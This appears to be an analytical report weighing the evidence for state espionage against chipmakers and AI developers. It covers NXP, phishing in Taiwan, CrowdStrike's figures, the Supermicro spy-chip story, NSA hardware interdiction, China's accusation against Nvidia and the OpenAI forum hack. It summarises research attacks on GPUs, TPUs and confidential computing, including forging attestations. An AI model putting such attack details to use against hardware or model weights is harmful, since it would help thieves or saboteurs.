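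The intruders took large amounts of data from the network, but it is unclear which designs or software this included. NXP confirmed that they stole intellectual property and said that the theft caused no material damage. In its annual report for 2019, NXP told investors that it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems" in January 2020 and was still assessing what had been taken. By February 2025, NXP said that no cybersecurity incident had ever materially affected it, according to Board Cybersecurity's *NXP Semiconductors N.V. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025).

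These statements don't contradict NRC. "Material" is a term from securities law for something that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a company can go on selling chips as before after a copy of its designs is stolen. NXP's admission of the theft is the most reliable part of the story, because the company had strong reasons not to disclose it.

Later accounts stated the attribution more firmly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in an American think tank's database of state cyber operations, calls Chimera "a Chinese threat actor" and lists China as the suspected state sponsor, but omits the earlier qualifier of moderate confidence. CyCraft, Fox-IT, NRC, Ars Technica and the database all agree, but they are not five independent sources. Only CyCraft and Fox-IT examined victims' computers, and Fox-IT knew of CyCraft's work when it published.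 Someone very likely stole proprietary files from NXP, and the thieves were likely Chinese, but it is much less certain that a government sent them.

### Phishing in Taiwan and break-ins in South Korea

In July 2025 Proofpoint, an American company that filters email, described phishing campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or typing their password into a fake page. Proofpoint distinguished four sets of activity and gave each a provisional name:

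| Name | When | What the senders did |
|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury | October 2024 | Wrote to legal staff at a chip company, apparently to build trust before sending malware |
| UNK_SparkyCarp | March 2025 | Tried to collect passwords at a chip company with a fake login page |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May 2025 | Posed as an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies |
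| UNK_FistBump | May and June 2025 | Posed as graduate students looking for work and wrote to recruiters at chip companies |

Proofpoint attributed the campaigns to groups aligned with the Chinese state. Part of the evidence was that UNK_FistBump used a backdoor called Voldemort, which Proofpoint had previously seen only from one known Chinese group. Proofpoint still treated the two groups as separate because UNK_FistBump loaded and controlled its malware differently. That was sensible, because Chinese groups often share tools. The prefix "UNK" marks activity that Proofpoint has not yet assigned to an established group.

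What the campaigns achieved is unknown. A company that filters email, such as Proofpoint, sees the messages arrive but usually not what happens on a computer after someone opens one. Proofpoint reported no stolen designs, and none of the Taiwanese chip companies publicly confirmed a break-in. The campaigns are good evidence that someone was interested in the industry in 2025, but not that anything was stolen. The interest went beyond engineering, since the analysts could have provided market information but not chip designs.

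*China Wants A Piece Of The Semiconductor Industry*, the games website Tech4Gamers' version of the story, gives the number of targeted organisations as 15 to 20. It also calls the four sets of activity "a team" and says they were "sabotaging" the industry, although Proofpoint had described neither cooperation nor sabotage.

The North Korean cases in South Korea have the opposite problem, because an intelligence agency reported what was stolen but published almost no evidence about who took it. In March 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) announced that North Korean hackers had broken into two makers of chip manufacturing equipment, one in December 2023 and the other in February 2024. It said the hackers got in through servers connected to the internet and took product designs and photographs of facilities. The NIS suggested that North Korea might be preparing to make its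 own chips because sanctions prevent it from buying them.

The hackers mostly used programs already installed on the victims' servers. This technique, called living off the land, helps hackers avoid detection and leaves investigators few hacking tools to compare with those from other attacks. The NIS probably based its attribution on something else, perhaps intercepted messages or servers it was already watching, but it did not say. It also gave no confidence level and did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot ask them for their accounts. The NIS knows North Korean hackers as well as anyone does, but it works for a government that is officially still at war with North Korea. It seems reasonable to accept that the break-ins happened and that North Korea was likely responsible, but to treat the motive as a guess. Equipment drawings would not get North Korea far without the parts and engineers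 to build the machines.

None of these cases involves the designer of a leading AI chip or a frontier AI developer, though frontier developers have reported other intrusions. The cases show that intruders with valid passwords can stay in a large chip company's network for two years or more, so anything stored on such a network, including training methods, could be exposed.

### What the 58 percent counts

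On 9 June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, announced that China-linked groups "drove more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the technology sector in the year to 31 March 2026. The sector as counted here includes hardware, software and chip companies as well as IT consultants, so most of the victims probably have little to do with developing AI models.

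TechInformed gives the full breakdown. The last column is an inference from the percentages.

| Groups linked to | Share of intrusions | Number, if there were 41 in all |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 24 |
| North Korea, without FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | 22% | 9 |
| Iran | 14.6% | 6 |
| Russia | 4.9% | 2 |

The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 41, and the only other total below 100 is 82. A larger total could give the same percentages, but if there had been many hundreds of intrusions, it would be surprising for the percentages to fit a total as small as 41. If the total was 41, moving three intrusions from China to another country would cut China's share to 51 percent.

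FAMOUS CHOLLIMA is CrowdStrike's name for North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike left them out because there were so many that they would have skewed the data. That is defensible if the question is who spies on technology companies, since these workers mostly want their salaries. But the omission greatly changes the headline figure, because CrowdStrike also reported that they accounted for 47 percent of all state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which a person types commands instead of relying on automated malware. In the notes to a podcast, CrowdStrike described the 58 percent as a share of interactive intrusions too. The two figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 105 percent.

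Suppose that the table covers the 53 percent that remain once FAMOUS CHOLLIMA is removed. The shares of all state-sponsored intrusions would then be:

China: 0.585 × 0.53 = 0.31

North Korea: 0.47 + (0.22 × 0.53) = 0.59

On that reading, CrowdStrike could have announced that North Korea was behind 59 percent of the intrusions. This assumes that CrowdStrike counted the same kind of event both times, which it may not have. Criminals carried out 65 percent of all interactive intrusions against the sector.

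The shares also depend on what CrowdStrike can see. It mainly sees the computers that run its software and the companies that hire it after a break-in, and 45 percent of the interactive intrusions it saw in the sector were at North American companies. The four countries' shares add up to 100 percent, so spying on technology companies by any other state, such as the United States or Israel, is missing, either because CrowdStrike saw none or because it did not count it. The table also includes only intrusions that CrowdStrike has attributed to a country, and attribution is easier for groups it has followed for years.

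### Whether the intruders took AI material

CrowdStrike's (2026) summary of the report gives three examples of Chinese activity. A group it calls SUNRISE PANDA targeted mail servers in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. MURKY PANDA tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in several sectors, most of them American. WARP PANDA exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access. None of the examples mentions a stolen model, training method or chip design. CrowdStrike inferred the interest in AI from China's wish to become self-sufficient in technology.

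That inference is reasonable, but CrowdStrike worded it very differently for different readers. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) stayed close to the cautious summary, while The Washington Times (2026) followed the press release and went slightly further.

| Where it appeared | How it described the interest in AI |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, summary | AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" |
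| CrowdStrike, download page | The groups "Target AI and IP" |
| CrowdStrike, press release | "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build" |
| eWeek | AI capabilities are "likely high-value targets" |
| The Washington Times | The groups "are stealing valuable AI technology" |

The wording about the 340 organisations changed in a similar way. The summary described password attacks by MURKY PANDA "against" them, while the press release said its campaign "impacted" them. Password attacks can fail, and CrowdStrike did not say how often these succeeded.

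China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejected what it called smears. CrowdStrike's own examples are a better reason to doubt its headline, because they don't support it. The figures do support a narrower claim, that Chinese groups often break into the technology companies CrowdStrike watches.

### FBI cases and Chinese intelligence staff

Official case counts measure the FBI's work rather than the number of thefts, though they look firmer than a security company's percentages. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that almost half of the bureau's nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases were related to China, and that it opened a new one about every ten hours. In January 2022 he said it had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology, and opened a new case about every 12 hours. Those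 rates work out to about 876 and 730 new cases a year, so the pace had slowed if Wray was counting the same thing both times.

Nobody can convert the FBI's 2,000 investigations into a number of thefts. An investigation begins with a suspicion, and some end in charges while others end when agents find nothing. The total also rises whenever the FBI assigns more agents to China, even if Chinese spying stays the same. Counterintelligence cases also include matters other than technology, such as attempts to recruit officials or intimidate dissidents. There are far fewer prosecutions. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative by the end of 2021, and not all of them were about theft. The other suspicions weren't necessarily baseless, because the FBI may prefer to watch a spy or warn a company without going to court.

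Estimates of how many people work for Chinese intelligence are even less direct evidence of theft. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* reported that China deploys about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel, far more than American and European agencies. The newspaper took the number from The Wall Street Journal, which attributed it to an unnamed European intelligence agency. The number came with no method or range, so readers can't tell how the agency arrived at it.

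The number covers the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. China has well over a million police officers, so the agency must have counted only some of them, and the total depends heavily on which ones. All three bodies do much of their work inside China or on matters unrelated to technology. Comparing the total with the staff of a Western spy agency is unfair unless the Western figure also includes domestic security and part of the police. The estimate doesn't give the number of people assigned to foreign technology, which would be far more useful to a company that wants to know whether someone will try to steal its designs.

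Wray told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. The Korea Daily misreports this as an FBI estimate that China's state-backed hackers outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by the same ratio. For that to be true, China would need ten million hackers even if the American workforce were only 200,000 people.

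## Judging claims of tampered servers and backdoored chips

Hardware tampering should be easier to prove than hacking. The owner of a tampered server can photograph it, X-ray it and pass it to a second laboratory, whereas usually only the victim and its investigators can see the traces left in a hacked network. Yet the best-known claim of tampering, about servers made by the American company Supermicro, remains unproven after eight years.

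### The 2018 story about Supermicro

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro's motherboards, the main circuit boards of its servers. According to the summary of the allegations in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018), secret design changes at the factory had made room for a custom chip on boards for Elemental, a video-compression server company that Amazon bought in 2015. The affected customers supposedly included Amazon, Apple and more than two dozen companies that Bloomberg didn't name.

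The chip reportedly connected to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators repair or restart a server remotely. Anyone who controls it can do much the same. The story alleged access more than theft, and Apple (2018) pointed out that nobody had claimed customer data was involved.

Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources. Six were current or former senior national security officials, according to Krebs on Security (2018), a site run by a security journalist. Others worked at the companies. Bloomberg defended the story by saying that it had taken more than a year and over 100 interviews, and that the 17 sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That statement leaves out how many confirmed the chip itself and whether any had seen one. The central claim could rest on only two or three sources, with the rest confirming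 other parts of the story.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted by name in the story, later gave more reason to doubt its sourcing. He had explained to the reporters how an implant could work in theory. He then said on a podcast that the published scenario "didn't make sense" to him, and that its details matched his hypothetical ones suspiciously well. A real attacker might have chosen the same obvious design. But if the reporters described his example to their sources and asked whether it was right, the sources' agreement would not be fully independent confirmation.

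Days later, Bloomberg published a second article, alleging that an unnamed American telecommunications company had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server. emptywheel's *Still Rattled*, a critical commentary, notes that although this article had a source on the record, it did little to satisfy the sceptics because Bloomberg again produced no equipment for anyone to examine.

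### How much the denials are worth

Apple and Amazon both denied Bloomberg's report in detail. Apple said it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it over the previous year and had found nothing. It said it had never found a malicious chip, had never contacted the FBI about one, and was under no gag order. It also corrected details, saying for instance that Topsy, a search company it owned, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000.

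Amazon's cloud business issued an equally specific denial. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* says that Amazon commissioned one outside security assessment before it bought Elemental. The assessors reported no altered chips, and Bloomberg admitted it had never seen their report. Amazon also denied that it had found the chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the equipment there to get rid of them. It said new Chinese regulations had required the transfer.

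A company with something to hide would more naturally say little, or use a careful phrase such as "no material damage". A false denial like Apple's would be risky, because a former employee with a document could disprove it, and Apple repeated the denial in a letter to Congress. Apple would therefore be considerably more likely to issue such a denial if the story was wrong. The people who wrote it might not have known about any discovery, since the story said that Apple had kept it secret even internally. But Apple said it had asked across several teams, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, said he had been involved in the discussions with Bloomberg from the start.

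The official statements vary more than summaries of them suggest. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* quotes the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. An agency can truthfully say this without investigating, and the statement relies on the companies' own accounts, so it adds little independent evidence.

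Later statements were firmer. At a Senate hearing on 10 October, the homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, said her department had no evidence supporting the article. The same day, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said government investigators had found nothing. HSToday reports that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, also said he had seen no evidence. The FBI's response mattered most because Bloomberg's sources said it had investigated the chips. CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is 'very real'* reports that the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told a senator to "be careful what you read", but cited the bureau's usual practice of neither confirming nor denying an investigation.

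### What the outside audit could detect

Supermicro hired an investigations firm to test its boards and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). According to the company, the firm examined a "representative sample" that included the type of board pictured in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co and added that it had also checked software and design files.

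Supermicro paid for the audit and did not say how many boards the firm tested. The number matters a great deal. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the auditors tested 50 boards at random. If one board in ten had an implant, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent. If only one board in a thousand had an implant, the chance would be

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An audit of that size would have been good evidence against an implant in a large share of Supermicro's boards, but almost no evidence against a few altered boards sent to chosen customers. The check of the design files helps only if the attackers changed Supermicro's own files, and a factory could have changed its copy instead.

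Supermicro had complained in an earlier letter to customers that it is hard to prove something did not happen. The complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to expect Bloomberg to provide the evidence.

### The 2021 sequel

In February 2021 the same two reporters published a longer article. According to Gizmodo, it drew on more than 50 mostly unnamed people, including at least 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Five of the officials said the FBI had monitored a small group of Supermicro workers from around 2012 under foreign intelligence surveillance warrants. The allegation was that Chinese agents had infiltrated Supermicro or its suppliers, and nobody accused the company itself of wrongdoing.

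The sequel also had named sources, but none of them said he had examined a chip. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, said Air Force officials told him in a briefing that the chip had been designed into the board. Mike Janke, who co-founded a venture capital firm, gave a better account because he had heard directly from people who handled the evidence. In the passage quoted by the technology blog Pixel Envy, he said that two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the government and told him what they found. The people who examined the boards have not spoken publicly.

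In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) notes that Bloomberg's sequel mentioned Apple and Amazon only to say that they had demanded a retraction. Reporters with new evidence about the two most famous alleged victims would surely have used it. Hackett also quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher, who thought the claim was far too big for "third- and fourth-hand sourcing".

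The sequel did persuade Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer. His 2018 post on Schneier on Security, *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, had argued that somebody would have published a photograph of the chip by then, and that spies had easier ways to get a backdoor into network equipment. In a later post, *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, he quoted Quinn's account and concluded that he seemed to have been wrong. But Quinn's account doesn't address either objection. Schneier added in the comments that he knew independently that the Defense Department took the threat seriously and was funding research on it. That shows the department thought such attacks were possible or likely in future, but not that it had found one on a Supermicro board.

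Supermicro (2021) called the follow-up story "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments and said it could not confirm the new claims. No other news organisation seems to have confirmed since then that the chips exist.

### The best case that something happened

The investigation probably existed, since so many former officials described it. They could still have been wrong about the chip, because the sequel combined several kinds of incident, and only some of the accounts involved an extra chip. The sequel said that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of servers sending data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine, which is altered firmware in a normal component. It also said that in 2014 Intel found intruders who had got in through malware from a supplier's update website, which requires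 no altered hardware.

These differences are easily lost in retelling. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, attributed the 2010 incident to "secret chips" and called the Intel one "similar". If a trade journalist can confuse malicious code on a chip with a malicious chip, an official repeating a briefing from memory could too. Tait similarly suggested, in a reaction collected in Michael Tsai's blog post *The Long Hack* (2021), that a source might have misunderstood a defensive briefing, in which the FBI warns a company about a possible threat.

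Some independent evidence supports the firmware version. Apple admitted that in 2016 it found an infected driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a laboratory, though it judged the infection accidental. Leaked American intelligence files from 2012 appear to refer to Chinese military malware for the BIOS, the firmware that runs before the operating system. In 2022 the Russian security company Kaspersky described malicious firmware called MoonBounce and attributed it to a known Chinese hacking group.

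The whole affair is easier to judge as four separate claims. The last column gives rough judgements, not calculations.

| Claim | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI investigated possible tampering with Supermicro products | 14 former officials, five of whom described surveillance warrants | Supermicro says no agency ever contacted it, which a secret investigation would explain | Likely |
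| Chinese hackers interfered with firmware or updates for some Supermicro servers | The sequel's accounts, and similar Chinese malware elsewhere | No published technical analysis of these incidents | Perhaps an even chance |
| Someone added chips to a few boards for chosen customers | Janke's and Quinn's second-hand accounts | No board, photograph or document | Unlikely |
| Apple and Amazon found added chips in their servers | Some of the original 17 sources | Detailed denials, and a sequel that added nothing | Very unlikely |

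Supermicro has since become an important maker of AI servers. In a separate matter, prosecutors have charged one of its co-founders over the alleged smuggling of chips to China (Fortune, 2026).

### Evidence that would have settled it

A single tampered board would have provided most of the proof needed. Investigators would need its serial number and purchase records to show where it came from and who had handled it. They could then X-ray it and compare it with the design and with other boards from the same batch. Two laboratories with no stake in the result should get the same answer. FitzPatrick told The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* that a server has hundreds of active components, and that defining a trustworthy "gold standard" to compare it with is difficult to impossible. This makes it hard to certify a server as clean, but it matters less when investigators already have a suspicious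 chip, because they can remove it, study its circuits and record what it sends over a network.

Even then, the board would prove only that someone had tampered with it. To connect the chip to the Chinese military, investigators would need other evidence, such as payments to the factory or a control server already tied to a military unit.

Bloomberg published neither the outside assessment that supposedly alerted Amazon nor a named FBI official's account of the examination. Either would have helped support its story in the absence of a tampered board.

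No altered board has surfaced in eight years, which counts more heavily against the large version of the story, in which chips reached about 30 companies, than against the small one, in which attackers altered only a handful of boards and the government seized them all. If the large version were true, there would be perhaps a 10 percent chance that no board would surface in that time. If there were no chips, it would be certain that none would. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, and if the sources alone made the large version 50 percent likely, its probability would fall to about 9 percent. Under the small version, the chance of never seeing a board might be 80 percent, so the ratio is 0.8 and the same starting probability would fall only to about 44 percent. A reader may well think 50 percent is too high a starting figure, but from any lower shared figure, the large version would still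 lose more probability than the small one.

### Tampering that spy agencies are known to have done

Most people who reject the Supermicro story accept that the NSA has tampered with network equipment. The evidence comes mainly from files that Edward Snowden, a contractor, took from the agency and gave to journalists in 2013. In a June 2010 article on an internal news site, an NSA employee described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers, took them to a secret location, installed implants called beacons, repacked them and sent them on.

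In the article's example, the NSA learned that Syria's state telecommunications company had ordered equipment for its internet backbone, and put beacons in it at what it called a "load station". Several months after delivery, one of the beacons contacted the NSA. The agency found it could also reach the national mobile phone network, so it began collecting records of who called whom, when and from where. Slides from 2013 describe a similar operation against equipment that a customer had ordered from a manufacturer in China for a classified telephone network.

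The other well-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million. They had many of its machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's products. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in February 2020.

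| Operation | What the agency did | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and the Syrian telecommunications company | Put beacons in equipment during delivery | The NSA's own account, with photographs of the general method |
| NSA and a classified telephone network | Put beacons in an intercepted order from China | Slides from an NSA programme review |
| French intelligence and Senegal's security services | Supplied computers and fax machines that it could read from | A US intelligence page citing a source with "indirect access" |
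| CIA, BND and Crypto AG | Owned the manufacturer and weakened its products | Internal histories from both agencies, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry |

The Senegal case is much weaker than the others because it is one agency's second-hand report about another. The rest are convincing because people who took part, or their own agencies, wrote the accounts for colleagues. These writers might have exaggerated a success (the 2010 article reads like a boast), but they had little reason to invent an operation that their colleagues could check. The files also concern identifiable customers and equipment. The US government charged Snowden with stealing its documents, which would make little sense if they were forgeries.

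People with other interests confirmed the Crypto AG operation. A former German official who had overseen the intelligence services did so publicly, and the Swiss inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company.

Crypto AG is also the best argument against dismissing Bloomberg's story too confidently. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the company's machines. The company denied it, and anyone who trusted that denial over the next 25 years was wrong. Most employees did not know about the rigging, so many of the people who denied the story may have been sincere. But the machines had a subtle mathematical weakness, and a customer could use one for decades without noticing it. An extra chip is much easier to find once someone knows where to look, and Bloomberg's story gave a great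 many owners of Supermicro servers a reason to look after October 2018.

The documented operations also differ in kind from the one Bloomberg described. The NSA altered particular shipments to particular customers, and the CIA and BND controlled the manufacturer. An agency that secretly alters boards at somebody else's factory has to involve people it doesn't control, and it leaves evidence with many customers. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that such an attack was plausible but highly risky, and spies had many less risky alternatives.

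China may well have carried out interceptions too. A secret 2009 estimate by American intelligence agencies said that China was "probably" conducting supply chain operations, but that the agencies lacked the access and technology to detect them reliably. The public knows more about American tampering because Snowden copied American files, and no comparable collection has come from the Chinese military.

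### China's accusation against Nvidia

China was the accuser in the case of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese customers with its performance limited to comply with American export rules. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and supply documents about them.

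In the statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia. American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting them down. The regulator did not mention any examination of an H20.

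Much of the case therefore consisted of Americans' statements about what chips could or should do. Senator Tom Cotton and others had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require advanced AI chips to include location verification. Bill Foster, a congressman who supported the idea, said that many chips, including Nvidia's, already contained the necessary technology, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a Vietnamese report. Foster was arguing that a location check would be easy to add, and a chip can have the parts for one without anyone having built a secret check into it.

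In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued against adding them because hackers could use them too. Nvidia's commercial interest is better evidence than its denial, since the company could lose customers everywhere if a backdoor were discovered. But the NSA didn't need the manufacturer's consent to put beacons in equipment bound for Syria, so an honest manufacturer might not know that its products had been tampered with.

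A deliberate backdoor in the H20 looks unlikely on the public evidence. China had every opportunity to prove its claim, with large numbers of H20s and plenty of engineers able to study them. The regulator does not seem to have published a technical finding in the 16 months since the accusation, though it might keep one secret so that it could study the backdoor. China also had other reasons to make the accusation, including encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips and warning Washington against the location proposals.

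China's later decisions about the more powerful H200 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Beijing withheld approval for the first months of 2026 and then lifted its ban on imports. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* reported in November 2026 that Beijing was still slow to approve purchases. If Beijing were convinced that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips, it probably would not have let Chinese companies buy any, unless it needed them badly enough to take the risk.

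Meanwhile Nvidia had built a location check of its own, as optional software that customers install. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains that it estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A signal travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the chip can be no further away than

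200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. This check might show that a chip is still in Texas, but it can't show which building in Shanghai a chip is in.

The tool isn't a backdoor, because Nvidia announced it and customers choose whether to install it. A mandatory check would be harder for a Chinese owner to accept even if it were public, particularly if it included a remote shutdown.

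Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia had still not released the tool in October 2026. It also reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips in that network without using a backdoor. Nvidia's ordinary monitoring software was reachable from outside the network, and it sometimes doesn't ask for a password. Lava couldn't tell where in the network the chips physically were.

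### Attacks in the laboratory

University researchers have attacked AI hardware and published the results, so these attacks are much better documented than any alleged state operation. They vary widely in the access they require.

GPUHammer, which Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto presented in 2025, exploits a weakness called Rowhammer. Reading the same rows of a memory chip very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The researchers flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000. One well-placed flip ruined an image-recognition model, because its weights were stored in a format where changing a single bit can multiply a number by 65,536. The attack can sabotage a model but doesn't reveal its weights.

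The researchers found no bit flips in an Nvidia A100, which uses high-bandwidth memory and is closer to the hardware that frontier AI developers rely on. Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a flip.

In 2026 members of the Toronto group followed it with GPUBreach, which used bit flips to corrupt the tables that determine which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. An ordinary program could then read and change other programs' data, and then take control of the whole computer. This is more relevant to theft, because a model's weights sit in GPU memory while the model runs. The attacker would still have to share a vulnerable GPU with the model, and frontier developers usually have whole servers to themselves.

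TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix, describes an attack on confidential computing. This technology encrypts a program's data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it, and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, to prove that the protection is on. It is meant to let an AI developer run its model in someone else's data centre without trusting the staff. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected modes. With those keys they could forge attestations, including ones that made an AI program on an Nvidia GPU seem protected when it was not.

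Nvidia's location tool also relies on its GPUs' confidential-computing functions, and a smuggler has as much physical access to a server as these researchers did. No one has yet shown whether the same approach would defeat the tool.

In an attack called TPUXtract, published in December 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University worked out the architecture of a model running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for cameras and other devices. They used a probe to measure the chip's electromagnetic signals while it ran the model, and recovered the architecture one layer at a time, at about three hours per layer. They did not recover the weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy. The Edge TPU is also far simpler than the TPUs in Google's data centres, which run much larger models across many chips at once.

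| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | Nvidia RTX A6000 | Permission to run programs on a GPU that the victim also uses | Eight bit flips; one cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% | Nvidia advised turning on ECC, which can slow models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory |
| GPUBreach (2026) | Nvidia GPUs with the same type of memory | The same | Access to other programs' GPU memory, then control of the computer | Nvidia referred users to its 2025 advice |
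| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory; Nvidia's confidential computing | Physical access and administrator control | Secret keys recovered with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel and AMD said that physical attacks were outside what the technology is meant to stop |
| TPUXtract (2024) | Google Edge TPU | A probe beside the running chip | Architecture recovered with 99.91% accuracy | No public reply, it seems |

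Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable as a description of their products, but it means that a developer who rents servers abroad still has to trust anyone who can open them. A government can get someone into a data centre on its own territory far more easily than a criminal can, so TEE.fail is more useful to states than its need for physical access might suggest.

### From possible to done

A laboratory demonstration makes a state attack more probable because it removes one reason for doubt. The size of the effect depends on how much doubt there was. A state can't have carried out an attack that doesn't work, so

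P(attack took place) = P(attack is feasible) × P(attack took place, if feasible).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an attack is feasible and, if it is feasible, a 20 percent chance that a state has used it. The chance that a state has used it is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. A convincing demonstration raises the chance that the attack is feasible to 100 percent, and the chance that a state has used it to 20 percent. For a second reader who also started at 10 percent but was already 90 percent sure that the attack was feasible, the same demonstration raises the chance of use only to about 11 percent. Further demonstrations of the same attack would not change either reader's estimate, because the remaining doubt is about what states have done.

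This is why new research on implants adds little support to the Supermicro story. The NSA's files had already shown by 2014 that a spy agency could put hidden access into network equipment. Demonstrations also greatly outnumber known attacks. Trammell Hudson, who helped discover a set of firmware flaws in Apple laptops, told The Intercept that most security conferences produce several new examples of vulnerable firmware, yet he could name only one public case of attackers using malicious firmware. A few others, including MoonBounce, have come to light since. Hudson thought that either the industry was bad at detecting such attacks or spies saved them for very select targets.

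Someone can accept that an attack is feasible and still reject a report that it happened. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, thought the attack Bloomberg described would have worked, and found the story disturbing for that reason. But he didn't believe the story in 2018 or in 2021, and said he would wait for another news outlet to confirm it.

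## What AI developers report about theft from them

AI developers know more than anyone about thefts from them, because they hold the logs. But they also choose which incidents to make public, and they want things from the governments that read their reports. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search those companies' logs, so readers have to judge their reports by how specific they are, what the developer gains by publishing them, and whether anyone else saw the same activity.

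### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, according to The Star's reprint of the Times article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

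OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either. They saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

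The public knows almost nothing about the intruder beyond what OpenAI's executives believed. They may well have been right, since they had the logs. But their belief also justified keeping quiet, and the FBI might have recognised an intruder whom OpenAI had never come across. It is also unclear how much the hacker learned. A forum post could reveal a training method, but nobody has published what these posts contained.

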